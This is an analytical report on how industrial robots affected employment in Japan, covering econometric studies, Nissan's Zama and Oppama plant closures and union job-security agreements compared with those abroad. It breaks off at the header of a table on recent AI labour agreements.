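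Spending on robots in Japan rose more than fivefold between 1978–1982 and 1988–1992, then fell by almost half by 2013–2017. The mix of robots each industry bought was more stable. The table shows how industries divided their spending in 1978–1982.

| Use | Electrical machinery | Transport machinery | All other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 76.3% | 7.1% | 2.3% |
| Welding and soldering | 3.0% | 46.4% | 13.7% |
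| Handling and machine tending | 9.4% | 23.5% | 47.3% |
| Processing | 6.0% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Dispensing | 1.7% | 4.6% | 6.3% |
| Other | 3.7% | 2.5% | 14.7% |

The researchers used such shares as weights to build a price index for each industry. The logarithm of the index is the weighted average of the logarithms of the prices for each use. If the price of welding robots halved and nothing else changed, the index would fall by 28% for transport machinery (0.5 to the power 0.464 is 0.725) but by only 2% for electrical machinery.

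Welding robots became cheaper faster than assembly robots. Adachi and colleagues found two technical reasons in the Japanese business press of the time. Robot makers adopted numerical control, and they replaced hydraulic drives with electric motors. If prices fell because of engineering and not because of how well car makers were doing, then comparing industries whose robots became cheaper at different speeds should show how robots affected employment.

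The study compared 12 manufacturing industries and the rest of the economy over eight five-year periods, which gives 104 observations. Employment data came from a national survey of about a million people. The analysis controls for permanent differences between industries, changes that affected all industries at once, workers' age, sex and education, imports, production abroad, and investment in information technology and other intangible assets.

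### More robots and more jobs

A 1% fall in robot prices increased the number of robots by 1.54% and employment by 0.44%. That is about 0.28% more jobs for each 1% increase in robots, the figure ITIF (2021) quotes in its summary of the research. The gain was similar for women and for workers overall, and for high-school and university graduates.

Output and product prices moved as the scale effect predicts. When robot prices fell by 1%, an industry's output rose by 0.62%. Its product prices fell by 0.26%, excluding electrical machinery, where computer prices were falling for other reasons. These figures imply that output rose by about 2.4% for every 1% fall in product prices.

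But the fall in product prices is too big for cheaper robots to explain directly. If robots make up 5% of an industry's costs, a 1% fall in their price cuts those costs by 0.05%. For the same fall to cut costs by 0.26%, robots would have to make up 26% of costs, and the researchers describe the robots' share as small. In standard theory, the same fall changes employment by (*ε* − *σ*) × *s* percent, where *ε* is the response of sales to price, *σ* is how easily robots can replace workers, and *s* is the robots' share of costs. With *ε* at 2.4 and *s* at 5%, employment could grow by at most 0.12%, even if *σ* were zero.

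The researchers answer that robots became more capable as they became cheaper, so a fall in price also indicates that robots can do new tasks, each with its own saving. This is plausible, but it makes the price index a proxy for technical progress in general. Other factory machinery was improving in the same years, and the analysis does not control for it separately.

Adachi and colleagues also compared local labour markets, defined as the areas within which people commute to work. Over 15 years, one more robot per 1,000 workers raised local employment by about 2% (2.2% in the paper's introduction, 1.9% in its detailed results). Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparable estimate for the United States is a fall of about 1.7%. Average hours in Japan fell by 1.9% and hourly pay rose by 4%, so workers earned about 2% more while working fewer hours. Employment of people over 50 did not clearly change.

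Taken literally, these numbers mean that one robot created 19 jobs in Japan and destroyed 17 in the United States. Both figures are hard to believe for a machine that did the work of one or two people. The local population in Japan also grew by 1.8%, almost as much as employment, so the Japanese figure includes people who moved into the area. The share of the population in work hardly changed in Japan, while it fell by 0.39 percentage points in the United States. Without migration, the difference between the two countries is therefore smaller than it first appears, with almost no effect in Japan and a loss in the United States.

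### Does the result hold up?

The most serious objection is that demand may drive robot prices. If car makers do well, they order more welding robots, and robot makers can then produce them more cheaply. Robot prices would fall and employment would rise, but the robots would not have caused the new jobs. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, found this problem in French data. Firms with growing sales imported robots and hired people at the same time, but automation driven by factors outside the firm led to job losses.

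Adachi and colleagues replaced each industry's robot price with the price other industries paid, and then with the price of exported robots. They also left out the two industries that bought most of the robots and adjusted prices for improvements in quality. The table gives the employment gain from a 1% fall in robot prices in each version of the analysis.

| Version of the analysis | Employment gain |
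|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.44% |
| Prices that other industries paid | 0.53% |
| Export prices | 0.41% |
| Without electrical machinery | 0.65% |
| Without transport machinery | 0.61% |
| Without either | 0.83% |
| Prices adjusted for quality | 0.02% to 0.04% |
| 1978–2012 only | 0.22% (could be zero) |
| 1978–2007 only | 0.11% (could be zero) |
| 1983–2012 only | 0.00% (could be zero) |

The first two replacement prices barely change the result. Industries whose robots later became cheaper had not been growing faster than others 15 years earlier, once other differences are taken into account. Leaving out the two big buyers makes the estimate larger, so their orders did not produce it. Dropping one use of robots at a time gives gains of 0.33% to 0.51%. Welding still has the most weight in the estimate, and an estimate based on assembly robots alone is much smaller than one based on welding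 robots.

Adjusting robot prices for quality shrinks the employment gain to a tenth of the main estimate or less. Part of this reduction comes from how the price is measured. A robot that costs the same but works twice as fast counts as cheaper, so the adjusted price falls much further, and the same number of new jobs is divided by a larger price fall. The effect is still positive, but the 0.44% cannot be read as the effect of making an identical robot 1% cheaper.

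Exports are another possible explanation, since Japanese car makers sold heavily abroad and exports made up 38% of transport machinery output in 1987. The researchers found that cheaper robots raised sales within Japan by 0.83% for each 1% fall in price, but found no evidence that they raised exports. They conclude that other countries could see the same gains. However, the export estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from a fall of about 0.8% to a rise of about 0.5%, so exports may have contributed something.

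The choice of years matters more than any of these checks. Without 2013–2017, the estimated gain falls by half and could be zero, and it also shrinks when the analysis stops in 2007. Adachi and colleagues say they need the long series to get a stable estimate, which is fair with only 13 industries, but the result does not establish that robots created jobs during the boom itself. Kikuchi, Fujiwara and Shirota (2023) also note in *Automation and the Disappearance of Routine Work in Japan* that Adachi and colleagues used a fixed value to fill in missing 2017 data on several kinds of capital, which may have biased the comparison between industries.

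Robert Dekle, an economist at the University of Southern California, independently reached a similar conclusion in a 2020 study. He separately estimated how robots affect employment by displacing workers, by adding jobs within an industry as its costs fall, and by adding jobs in all industries as the economy grows. Only the last effect was statistically significant. Robots per worker rose 15-fold between 1979 and 2012, and he calculates that this raised total employment by about 0.5% and employment of high-school graduates by 1.5%.

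A gain of 0.5% over 33 years is small, and the only clear evidence for it comes from growth in the wider economy. That is the hardest effect to attribute to robots, because the Japanese economy grew for many other reasons in the 1980s. Dekle's findings are better evidence against large job losses than for job creation.

### What replaced routine work

Kikuchi and colleagues studied which jobs changed by comparing 203 local labour markets over two periods, 1982 to 1997 and 1997 to 2012. To separate the effect of robots from that of rising demand, they used the prices of exported robots and subtracted the growth in robot numbers that an industry's rising output would have caused anyway.

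They found no effect on the share of people in work, overall or in any group by sex, age or education. Their estimate for the number of people employed is positive, but so uncertain that it is consistent with both no gain and a gain as large as the one Adachi and colleagues report.

The kind of work did change. For each additional unit of robot exposure, the share of workers in routine occupations, which include factory work, machine operation and construction, fell by 1.69 percentage points. About half of the fall was in manufacturing and half outside it. The share in non-routine service jobs rose by 1.40 points, which made up for more than four-fifths of the fall. The share in non-routine manufacturing jobs rose by only 0.28 points, which could be chance.

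These replacement jobs were not necessarily better. The researchers' "abstract" category includes managers and engineers but also clerks and sales staff, so a factory worker's son who became a shop assistant would count as part of the shift from routine to abstract work. Manual service jobs, such as cleaning and driving, did not clearly grow.

Almost all of the change was among workers aged 25 to 44 and people without a university degree. For those aged 45 to 64, the fall in routine work was less than half as large and could be zero. Attrition would produce this pattern, because it leaves fewer factory jobs for people who have not yet started work. The study did not follow individuals, though, so it cannot show whether young workers left factories or never entered them. Research on Germany and the United States has found that younger workers do most of the adjusting there too, so lifetime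 employment cannot be the only reason for the pattern.

Kikuchi and colleagues found no shift from regular to non-regular jobs. But their employment data exclude people who had a job but mainly kept house, and so miss many of the part-timers whom small firms hired to feed parts to their robots.

Arai, Fujiwara and Shirota (2021), in *Robot Penetration and Task Changes*, measured tasks instead of occupations. They used a Japanese database of job characteristics to score 130 occupations on five kinds of task, then averaged the scores for each industry, weighted by the number of regular workers in each occupation. When an industry's stock of robots doubled, its score for routine manual tasks fell by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, while its scores for analytical, interpersonal and routine office-type tasks rose.

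The result holds within manufacturing alone, which seems to conflict with Kikuchi and colleagues' finding that the new jobs were mostly in services. The two findings may be compatible, because an industry's average score for analytical work rises when it loses machine operators, even if it hires no engineers. Arai and colleagues interpret the result as growth in other kinds of work relative to routine manual work, which can happen without any increase in the number of those other jobs.

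They also compared the number of robots with the number of people in the matching occupation. The number of welders fell as welding robots spread, with a correlation of −0.89. For assembly robots and assemblers, the correlation was close to zero. These are only trends over time, and the number of welders might have fallen without robots. Still, they explain how car workers could see welding jobs disappear while economists found that employment in the car industry was rising.

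### Firms that gained and firms that lost

Studies of Japanese companies appear to conflict. Firms that bought robots during a recent tax break did not cut their total workforce. However, *Robotics technology and firm-level employment adjustment in Japan* (2021) found that when an industry installed more robots, its firms created more jobs but destroyed even more, so their employment growth fell.

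The second study counted robots by industry, so its firms include some that had few robots or none, and it does not identify which. It therefore cannot show whether firms that automated grew while competitors that were slower to automate shrank. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) reports in its literature survey that French and Spanish research found this pattern. If the same happened in Japan, one car maker's promise not to dismiss its workers would not have protected workers at a rival that lost its customers.

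### Why was the United States different?

In the United States between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per 1,000 workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25% to 0.5%, according to a study by Acemoglu and Restrepo cited in the review *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The review also cites a German study by Dauth and colleagues, which found that each robot displaced about two manufacturing jobs, while growth in services kept total local employment from falling. The German figure of about two manufacturing jobs per robot is not far from the 1.4 workers per robot that Koshiro calculated for X Motor.

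Germany therefore looks more like Japan than the United States does. In both countries, routine factory work shrank, services grew, and total employment held up. The question is why American workers did not find enough other jobs.

Dekle's explanation is that the United States has not used robots for long enough for the productivity gains to create jobs elsewhere. If so, the American losses should fade, but the evidence for a delay is thin. Robots are now common in American factories, with 307 per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024, more than two-thirds of the Japanese level, according to *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026). Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), a study by an AI company, found that over the past 50 years employment and wages fell more in the American jobs most exposed to robots than in other jobs. That finding concerns particular jobs and not total employment, so it does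 not refute Dekle, but it gives no sign that the workers most affected have recovered.

Japan's history also fits the timing explanation badly. Its robot numbers stopped growing in the 1990s, but the clearest job gains in Adachi and colleagues' data come from the end of the period. A delay of several decades could produce this pattern, but so could the missing data for 2017 or a change unrelated to robots. A more recent Japanese study, *The Impact of AI and Robots on Employment and Wages* (Fukao, Ikeuchi and colleagues, 2025), does not settle the question, because it covers 2009 to 2019 and measures occupations' risk of automation and investment in information technology rather than industrial robots alone.

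A labour shortage is a better explanation for the early years. A robot that fills an empty post lets a factory expand when it would otherwise have to turn down orders. ITIF attributes the Japanese result to this shortage and to costs that fell as production grew. The link Deng and colleagues found between labour shortages and early robot use supports this explanation, as does research on nursing homes, which are also short of staff. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2026), by Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, found that robots helped Japanese nursing homes keep and add staff. The explanation also predicts that robots created more jobs in the Japanese industries that were shortest of workers, but nobody has tested this.

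Adachi and colleagues prefer an explanation based on labour institutions. They argue that lifetime employment, seniority pay, bonuses and enterprise unions made workers less afraid of robots, so firms could adopt them early and expand. In April 2021 they interviewed managers at three robot makers, Kawasaki, Yaskawa and Fanuc, who all attributed early adoption to Japanese employment practices. They also cite a 1982 newspaper interview in which the head of the machine-tool maker Yamazaki said that Western unions were organised by occupation, which made it very difficult to transfer a lathe operator to other work.

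These witnesses sold machines and had an interest in saying nobody lost a job. Their account also does more to explain why Japan bought robots early than why employment grew afterwards. Germany fits their account poorly, because German unions bargained for whole industries and total employment held up there as well. Perhaps several kinds of institution can protect employment, or the growth of services mattered more than any of them.

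None of these studies isolates the effect of the union agreements. Adachi and colleagues discuss unions but do not include them in their estimates, and neither Dekle nor Kikuchi and colleagues measure them. Comparisons between Japanese industries also cannot show the effect of customs that most of their large firms shared. To measure the effect of a no-dismissal guarantee, researchers would have to compare similar companies with and without one, before and after the signing, and follow the workers who left. They would need a list of the agreements and their dates. Total employment would be a poor measure of the effect, because a guarantee like Nissan's did not fix the number of jobs.

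## Who was left outside the guarantee, and what happened when growth ended?

The guarantee protected only the regular employees of companies that had signed one. It did not cover temporary and part-time staff, workers at small suppliers or young people looking for a first job, and they bore much of the adjustment when growth slowed after 1973. When car sales fell after 1990, the large companies had to cut back internally too. Nissan stopped making cars at Zama, its showpiece of robot welding, but said it would lay nobody off. Instead, it planned to move workers as far as Kyushu and hire far fewer new ones.

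### Why security inside depended on growth

In a dual labour market, some workers have secure jobs and rising pay while others do similar work with neither. Koshiro uses three models of a company to explain why lifetime employment tended to produce such a market.

The stationary model describes a company that does not grow. For simplicity, nobody stays longer than ten years. Each year the company hires ten people at a wage of 1, and the wage of everyone who stays rises by 1 a year. One person in each year group quits every year, in theory the least efficient, so ten recruits become nine, then eight, and finally a single worker with ten years' service and a wage of 10. The company always has 55 employees, a wage bill of 220 and an average wage of 4, even though everyone who stays gets a yearly rise.

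In Koshiro's example, nine out of ten recruits leave early. Koshiro puts the yearly separation rate at 19.3%, but this is the average of the rates for the ten annual intakes. Nine of the 55 staff, or 16%, quit each year, and one more retires. If careers last 30 years, Koshiro's rate falls to 10%, and the share of all staff who quit or retire each year falls to about 6.5%, close to the 5% to 6% that Nissan's Takuro Endo expected to lose.

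In the growth model, everyone can stay and win promotion because the company keeps adding recruits beneath them. Koshiro does not say how fast the company has to grow. With the same wage steps and average wage, a company with ten-year careers would have to expand its workforce by about 21% a year to keep everybody, and one with 30-year careers by about 7%. Real pay scales were much flatter than the model's, so real companies could keep everybody with slower growth. But even X Motor, which almost tripled its output in the 1970s, needed only about 1.8% more labour a year. Koshiro thinks this need for expansion explains why Japanese companies cared more about market share than about return on investment.

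According to the stagnation model, large firms dismissed temporary workers and left vacancies open after the oil crisis, and later filled some of those vacancies with part-timers, who cost less. A regular job could thus become non-regular without its holder being dismissed.

Koshiro does not estimate how many Japanese workers had lifetime employment. It was an unwritten custom of large firms, so any figure for the 1980s depends on which workers one counts as covered.

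### Temporary workers and suppliers

For *Organization and Activities of the Japanese Enterprise Union*, Nomura interviewed managers and union officers at a car maker in 1987 and 1988. Nomura calls it Company A, but its founding date of 1920 and its plan for an American plant with the United Auto Workers union suggest it was Mazda. Every regular employee joined the union automatically, but part-timers and seasonal workers could not join.

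Nomura argues that management needed an "employment buffer" of peripheral workers and overtime to keep its regular staff secure. In the early 1970s, when the company was in serious trouble, it did not dismiss any regular employees or force them to retire "voluntarily". Instead, about 8,000 of them worked temporarily for car dealers. Nomura doubts that this protection would have survived a worse crisis, because the union would have had to accept voluntary retirement, as shipbuilding unions did.

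Workers at the company's suppliers had less protection. Its federation of unions included 38 unions at parts makers, and only 11 of those had a collective agreement with their employer. Smaller suppliers usually had no union, because their owners saw the firm as their own property and a union as an obstacle. Federation officials warned these owners that if they refused a union, their workers might organise in secret and join a more militant federation. This rarely persuaded them, and the federation had not managed to start any new unions recently.

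In 1987 the supplier unions won an average pay rise of 2.86%, slightly smaller than the 3.06% at the car maker, and a yearly bonus of 4.44 months' pay against 5.09. Losing orders was a bigger danger. In the early 1980s the car maker halved the number of firms from which it bought parts. The suppliers whose unions belonged to the federation kept their contracts, so the cuts fell on firms that mostly had weaker unions or none. A car maker's promise not to dismiss its own staff did not protect workers at suppliers that lost its business.

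Official pay figures show a wider gap across the whole economy. In the Ministry of Labour's 1992 wage survey, workers at firms with 10 to 99 employees earned 81% as much as those at firms with 1,000 or more. They had also been with their employer for an average of 10.4 years, compared with 15.5 at the larger firms, according to the Japan Institute of Labour's *Japan Labor Bulletin* (1993).

Small firms could not copy the large companies' methods of avoiding dismissals. When Mitsubishi Electric set up a subsidiary for 200 of its skilled men, The Christian Science Monitor said that only major companies could do this. A small workshop that bought a robot and hired a few part-timers to feed it had no other plant to send its machinists to.

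### Women and older skilled men

Few women had the long service on which lifetime employment depended. In the 1992 survey, the average woman had been with her employer for 7.4 years and earned 192,800 yen a month, or 61% of the average man's pay. The average man had 12.5 years' service, which explains part of the pay gap because pay rose with seniority. The figures exclude part-timers, including the housewives who fed parts to robots in small firms.

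Women also had little influence over what unions demanded. All 24 full-time officers of the union Nomura studied were men. The union employed ten women as secretaries, and they had no part in its decisions.

Older skilled men usually kept their jobs but could lose the work that gave them standing. Kunio Takasaki had operated a lathe for 34 years when robots took over his line, and he stayed on to watch them. He told the Monitor that he sometimes felt like crying when he looked at his hands, and that the machine now had more skill than he did.

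The sociologist Saga told Shorrock that as many as 70% of the workers at Nissan's Murayama plant had been moved temporarily at least once, to another factory or shop. Many older and skilled workers went to less skilled jobs, and Nissan laid off a few. Younger recruits with a technical education became the new elite of the shop floor. Saga, who described the older men as sad and isolated, was a critic of the union, but workers at other companies told the Monitor much the same. The 1983 agreement protected a Nissan worker's rank and pay, but it could not keep his skill in demand.

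### School-leavers in the 1980s

In 1983, when Nissan hired less than half its usual number of school-leavers and students, a manager at Zama said that people were reluctant to quit because the economy was weak. A careers counsellor at one Tokyo high school told the Monitor that job offers had fallen by at least 40% in a year. This was only one school in a weak year, and the counsellor could not have known how much of the fall was due to automation. Employers were still competing for some students. The Japan Engineering Academy was about to open the country's first department of "mechatronics", to teach people to build and operate robots, and its first 200 students already had more job offers than they could use.

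A Nissan executive hoped that new industries would provide work for the next generation. When the Monitor pointed out that such industries would probably be highly automated too, the executive called this "a really serious social problem for Japan in the years ahead".

### The closing of Zama

On 23 February 1993 Nissan announced that it would stop making cars at Zama in the spring of 1995. Shigemi Yahata of the Japan Institute of Labour, writing in the bulletin, gives weak demand as the first cause. Car output had dropped from a peak of 2.3 million to 2.11 million in 1992, and Nissan was making its first operating loss since its shares were listed.

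Automation also played a part. In the spring of 1992 Nissan had opened a second plant in Kyushu, in southern Japan, where robots with cameras fitted windscreens and doors. It had built the plant because it expected a shortage of workers, and when sales fell it struggled to earn back the investment. Nissan now had too many plants, one of them new and expensive, and it decided to move production of the Sunny, Zama's main model, to Kyushu, which already made a car with many of the same parts.

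The 1983 agreement covered dismissals caused by technology but not those caused by a fall in the market, so it offered Zama's workers little protection, even though the new Kyushu plant was part of the cause. Yahata's account of the talks does not mention the agreement, and the union bargained for new terms.

Management consulted the union's leaders in secret before the announcement, partly to keep inside information from leaking to the stock market. The union asked whether Nissan could cut output to 2 million cars and still keep Zama open. After several rounds of talks and meetings with members, it accepted the closure on the condition that Nissan would not dismiss anyone, ask for voluntary retirements, or cause anyone to lose their job through a forced relocation. These conditions suited a slump better than the 1983 text because they applied whatever the cause, but they covered only this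 closure.

Zama's workforce had already shrunk from 6,200 when Shorrock visited in 1983 to 4,000 ten years later. Of those 4,000, 1,500 would stay in the area to work on machinery, electronic parts and production engineering. The other 2,500 had to move, including 2,200 skilled workers, 1,600 of whom were married.

Robots already did most of the welding and painting at Zama, so many of the production workers who had to move were on the final assembly line, where much of the work was still done by hand. Automation had not saved the plant, but it had not directly displaced the people who lost their places there in 1995.

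Between late March and 20 April 1993, supervisors interviewed all 2,500 workers about where they wanted to go and their family circumstances. As a rule, workers would follow their work to Kyushu or to Murayama, near Tokyo. Those who could not move far would go to plants and centres within commuting distance. About 1,000 people, or 40%, would go to Kyushu, in proportion to the cars being transferred. Kyushu is about 600 miles from Oppama, another Nissan plant near Tokyo, according to TopAuto.

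In earlier transfers to Kyushu, Nissan had been able to choose people who could move easily, and it had offered incentives such as promotion. Many of those willing to move had already gone, some as recently as June 1992, when Nissan closed an older production plant at Zama. Those who remained were 42 on average, and their seniority made them hard to place, because a supervisor from Zama could take a post that someone in Kyushu was expecting. Workers could switch from car assembly to engine assembly quite easily, but an experienced assembler could not simply move to the division that built industrial machinery.

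Families objected most. Nissan made videos about Kyushu and asked people who had already moved there to come and talk to the families. A personnel official said that husbands could see what was happening at the company, while their wives and children asked why they should go to Kyushu for the company's convenience.

The personnel department hoped to move 80% to 90% of the surplus workers by August 1993. Yahata was writing before then, so the figures describe a plan and don't show how many people went to Kyushu, found a place nearer home or resigned. Nissan's spokesman said the company would lay off no one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nissan to Stop Making Cars at One of Its Japanese Plants*, but that promise did not rule out many resignations. At IBM Japan, just over 1,300 employees quit after relocations between October 1994 and January 1995, according to a later issue of the Japan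 Institute of Labour's *Japan Labor Bulletin*. Those who left said they were afraid of changing jobs or unable to do different work.

Zama stopped making cars in 1995, the first Japanese car plant to close since the Second World War, according to The Independent. In 1999 Nissan, by then deep in debt, announced that it would also close Murayama, where some of Zama's workers had moved.

### Fewer regular jobs after 1990

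The Zama closure was part of Nissan's plan to cut its workforce from 53,000 to 48,000 over three years by hiring less and not filling jobs left by retirees. If 5% of employees left each year, the low end of Endo's range, about 7,600 would leave over the three years. Nissan could then hire about 2,600 people, or fewer than 900 a year, compared with about 2,650 a year if it replaced everyone who left. Keeping the promise to existing staff would have closed about two-thirds of the usual openings to newcomers. If only 2.4% left each year, the rate for retirement alone, Nissan would have missed its target even with no hiring.

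Other large companies were also hiring far fewer people after recruiting heavily in the boom, according to the government's white paper on small businesses, which the bulletin summarises. But the white paper reported that large firms still wanted white-collar staff. Small firms were short of regular workers, so a school-leaver in 1993 could often find work, but less often in the companies where lifetime employment was strongest. The hiring slump deepened later in the decade, and people who left education in those years became known in Japan as the "employment ice age" generation.

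Regular jobs later declined in the electrical industry, which had bought the most robots in the boom. Shintani (2009), an official of the electrical workers' federation Denki Rengo, describes this in *請負・派遣労働者に対する労働組合の対応* ("How Unions Have Responded to Contract and Agency Workers"). The federation's membership fell from 864,000 in 1994 to about 600,000 in 2009, while the industry's sales rose by a fifth. Companies had restructured, moved production abroad, and replaced regular staff with agency workers and with contract workers, who are employed by a subcontractor but often work inside the client's plant.

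By 2006 regular employees made up 54.3% of the workers in the production workplaces the federation's researchers surveyed. Since 2000 the number of regular staff had fallen at 65.1% of plants, while agency workers had increased at 53.6% and contract workers at 45.2%. When Shintani wrote, about one in three employees across Japan was non-regular.

Automation helped companies fill factory jobs with people they did not have to keep. Electronic products had become so small and complex that machines did much of the work, leaving simpler jobs such as operating and watching equipment. Factories then developed computer systems that kept production running even when the workers changed often. Many of these jobs no longer required decades of experience. In the 1980s the unions had bargained over whether members would lose their jobs to machines, but by the 2000s automation could leave those members'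 successors without regular contracts while no member lost anything.

Unions had little influence over the change. Denki Rengo told its unions to demand consultation before companies brought in outside workers, and by June 2009 just over half of the 164 affiliated organisations had agreed this with management. But in a 2008 survey, 46.5% of unions said their company had neither consulted nor informed them about agency workers, and over 50% said the same about contract workers. A 2004 survey by the federation found that union officers were less willing than ordinary members to let agency and contract workers join the union.

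Many non-regular workers then lost their jobs in the financial crisis. In January 2009 Denki Rengo launched an appeal to help them with living costs and training. It hoped to raise 50 million yen from members and collected a little over 42 million, about 70 yen per member. It added 50 million yen from its own funds.

### Oppama

Nissan is now closing another plant near Tokyo, Oppama, again because of weak sales. The plant opened in 1961 and has made about 18 million vehicles. It was running at about 40% of capacity and needed about 80% to make a profit, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Nissan's regional production pivot*. Nissan lost 670.9 billion yen in the year to March 2025 and 533.1 billion the following year, which the Japanese business magazine *FACTA* (2026) attributes largely to poor sales and too much capacity. A guarantee against dismissal because of new technology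 would not apply to this closure.

| | Zama | Oppama |
|---|---|---|
| Car production ends | Spring 1995 | March 2028 |
| Production workers affected | 2,500 | About 2,400 |
| Main destination | Kyushu for about 1,000, Murayama for others | Kyushu for all who accept |
| Jobs kept in the area | About 1,500 | About 160, plus research facilities |
| Payments for leaving | Union barred the company from asking for voluntary retirements | Under discussion |

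According to Automotive World, Nissan said in July 2025 that workers at Oppama would keep their jobs there until production ended, and promised to discuss later arrangements with the union. Management told the union that month that most transfers would be to Kyushu, but some might be to other companies. In August, *Nissan considers job placement help for Oppama plant employees* (The Japan News, 2025) reported that Nissan would struggle to find posts for everyone willing to move. The union said it would join further talks only if management presented a concrete employment plan for every member at the plant.

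By November the company's basic plan was to transfer all 2,400, according to The Japan Times (2025). A joint committee was to discuss the moves, help with finding other jobs, and extra retirement payments for those who chose to leave. Interviews with individual workers would start in February 2026. At Zama the union had made Nissan promise not to seek voluntary retirements, so the payments may be a sign that the union now has less power. They may also suit some workers, because companies near Oppama are short of staff. In October 2025 the Kanagawa Labour Bureau set up a register for employers that wanted to hire anyone who left.

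In September 2026 Nissan said it would concentrate its Japanese production at three plants, one in Tochigi, north of Tokyo, and two in Kyushu. It would move Oppama's Note compact car to one of the Kyushu plants and two minivans from Kyushu to Tochigi. The company hopes to raise Japanese output from about 700,000 vehicles a year to 1 million over the next few years, according to Jiji Press' *Nissan Eyes Production Boost to 1 M. Units in Japan* (2026). A spokesperson said the reorganisation would not affect employment "for now". Kyushu will need the workers from Oppama if output rises as much as planned, but otherwise may not have enough work for them.

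Some workers may not have to move. The American defence company Anduril is one of several possible buyers of Oppama and wants to build military drones there, according to *U.S. defence firm Anduril in talks for Nissan plant to build drones* (Kelly, Shiraki and Takemoto, 2026). One of the article's sources said Anduril had offered to retrain the workers. In June 2026 Anduril had not decided how much of the site it needed and still had to win orders from Japan's military to justify the purchase.

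## What have unions won over robots abroad and over AI today?

Unions outside Japan rarely won the terms Nissan signed in 1983, and the American car workers who came closest gave up pay and work rules in return. Unions that have bargained over AI since 2023 have mostly done better on consultation and training than on jobs. Few of their agreements rule out dismissals or give workers a share of the savings from AI. Japan's 2025 AI law does not require employers to consult anyone.

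### Technology agreements in Britain

British unions began proposing "technology agreements" to employers in the 1970s. They asked for advance notice, job security, retraining, and a say in how the employer designed and installed new equipment, according to Deutsch's 1986 review, *International experiences with technological change*. Nissan's union made much the same demands in 1982.

Many employers signed the agreements, but few unions gained real influence over the technology. Deutsch blames disagreement over whether unions should help plan the changes. Researchers at Aston University examined a large number of the agreements in 1982 and found that most unions had taken a defensive approach and reacted to what employers did.

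In Britain 55% of the workforce was unionised, against 33% in Japan, but more than one British worker in ten was unemployed by the mid-1980s. Deutsch thought such agreements worked best with full employment and a spirit of cooperation, and Britain had neither. A British employer with falling orders would have had to spend more than Nissan to keep the same promise.

### Notice periods and laws

Some Canadian unions won more precise terms than Nissan's union did. The post office had to give its union a detailed description of any technological change at least 120 days before introducing it, and Saskatchewan's telephone company had to give at least a year's notice. Nissan only had to consult "in advance". A Canadian broadcasting contract protected everyone who had completed probation from layoffs and pay cuts caused by new equipment, a promise very close to Nissan's.

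Australian unions had no such success. A government inquiry in 1980 proposed ways to encourage unions and employers to cooperate, but most employers kept introducing technology without consulting anyone. The industrial tribunals were generally unwilling to interfere with what they saw as management's business.

Norway and Sweden backed bargaining with legal duties. Norway's Work Environment Act of 1977 required employers to tell employees and their union representatives about planned changes to the systems that controlled their work, to train them, and to let them take part in the planning. In Sweden, a 1982 agreement between the national employers' federation and the unions required a company planning a major change to describe its likely effects on jobs and working conditions. The company also had to pay for retraining and maintain workers' wages while they trained.

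At the Stockholm post office, for example, where about 4,700 women worked, management's first proposals threatened 500 to 600 jobs. In 1979 the union and management agreed to preserve the level of employment and to improve both the work and the service. Deutsch does not report how many jobs survived, and warns against treating either country as an unqualified success.

Strong unions did not keep robots out of Sweden. Deutsch writes that Sweden led the world in robots per head. That was out of date by 1986, since Tani's figures put Japan ahead after 1980, but Sweden was still one of the heaviest users. A legal duty to involve workers was therefore at least compatible with rapid automation.

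### What American car workers paid for security

The 1984 contract between General Motors (GM) and the United Auto Workers (UAW), the American car workers' union, set aside up to $1 billion over six years for people who lost their jobs to new technology, outsourcing or higher productivity. Workers with at least a year's service went into a "job bank", where they kept their pay while they retrained, filled in for others or waited for a vacancy. As at Nissan, the protection did not cover layoffs caused by falling sales.

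The budget, about $167 million a year, was small for a company of GM's size. If each person in the bank cost GM $50,000 a year in pay and benefits, the money could support about 3,300 people at a time, or roughly 1% of GM's approximately 350,000 union members. The union accepted modest pay terms in return, with one-off payments replacing wage rises in the second and third years.

Later contracts kept the jobs bank, and by the mid-2000s thousands of American car workers were being paid with no production work to do. The union gave it up in 2009, when the US government was rescuing GM. GM was closing plants and, unlike Nissan, often had nowhere to transfer workers.

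The 1985 agreement between the UAW and Saturn, a company GM had set up to build small cars, went further. Workers gave up 20% of GM's normal hourly pay in exchange for profit-sharing and bonuses for meeting production and quality targets. According to *Labor Gives to Make Saturn Work* (Garber and Fausey, 1986), the union also gave up the usual grievance procedure, seniority rights, fixed work rules and traditional job descriptions. In return, 80% of the workers got relatively secure jobs, and a union adviser joined Saturn's management staff.

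As in Japan, part of a worker's pay now depended on the company's results. For someone who would have earned $25,000 at another GM plant, $5,000 a year depended on bonuses and profits.

Saturn's promise covered more causes of job loss than Nissan's, because workers did not have to show that a machine had caused the loss. But Saturn could still lay people off after "unforeseen or catastrophic events" or in "severe economic conditions". Garber and Fausey thought this was a weak guarantee in a country that had spent half of the previous 120 years in recession. The UAW accepted it because it was losing members fast, and 47 car industry facilities had closed since 1980. GM discontinued the Saturn brand in 2010.

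GM had assured the UAW that Saturn would not be a precedent, but GM's chairman, Roger Smith, was soon talking about the need to "Saturnize" the industry.

### Nissan in Tennessee

Nissan did not apply its agreement abroad. In 1980 it chose Smyrna, Tennessee, for its first American car plant, and ran the plant without a union. The first truck came off the line in June 1983, three months after Nissan signed the memorandum on new technology in Japan.

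In July 1989 Smyrna's workers voted against joining the UAW by 1,622 to 711, after the company campaigned hard against the union. The ballot was secret, so it is better evidence of what workers wanted than the near-unanimous votes that Saga described at Nissan in Japan. But the result left the workers without a union contract, so management alone set the terms for introducing robots.

Nissan's choice suggests that it saw the 1983 agreement as a concession to keep peace with one union, not as a good way to run a factory. GM built the Saturn plant in the same state, where the law bars contracts that require workers to join a union or pay towards it. According to Garber and Fausey, the UAW had opposed the site "up until the last moment".

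### What agreements on AI contain

Six recent agreements can be compared with four terms from the Japanese case. Five of them cover AI or robots that use it, and the American dockworkers' contract covers port automation in general. "None reported" means published accounts of the agreement mention no such term.

| Agreement | Early consultation | No dismissals | Retraining | Share of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
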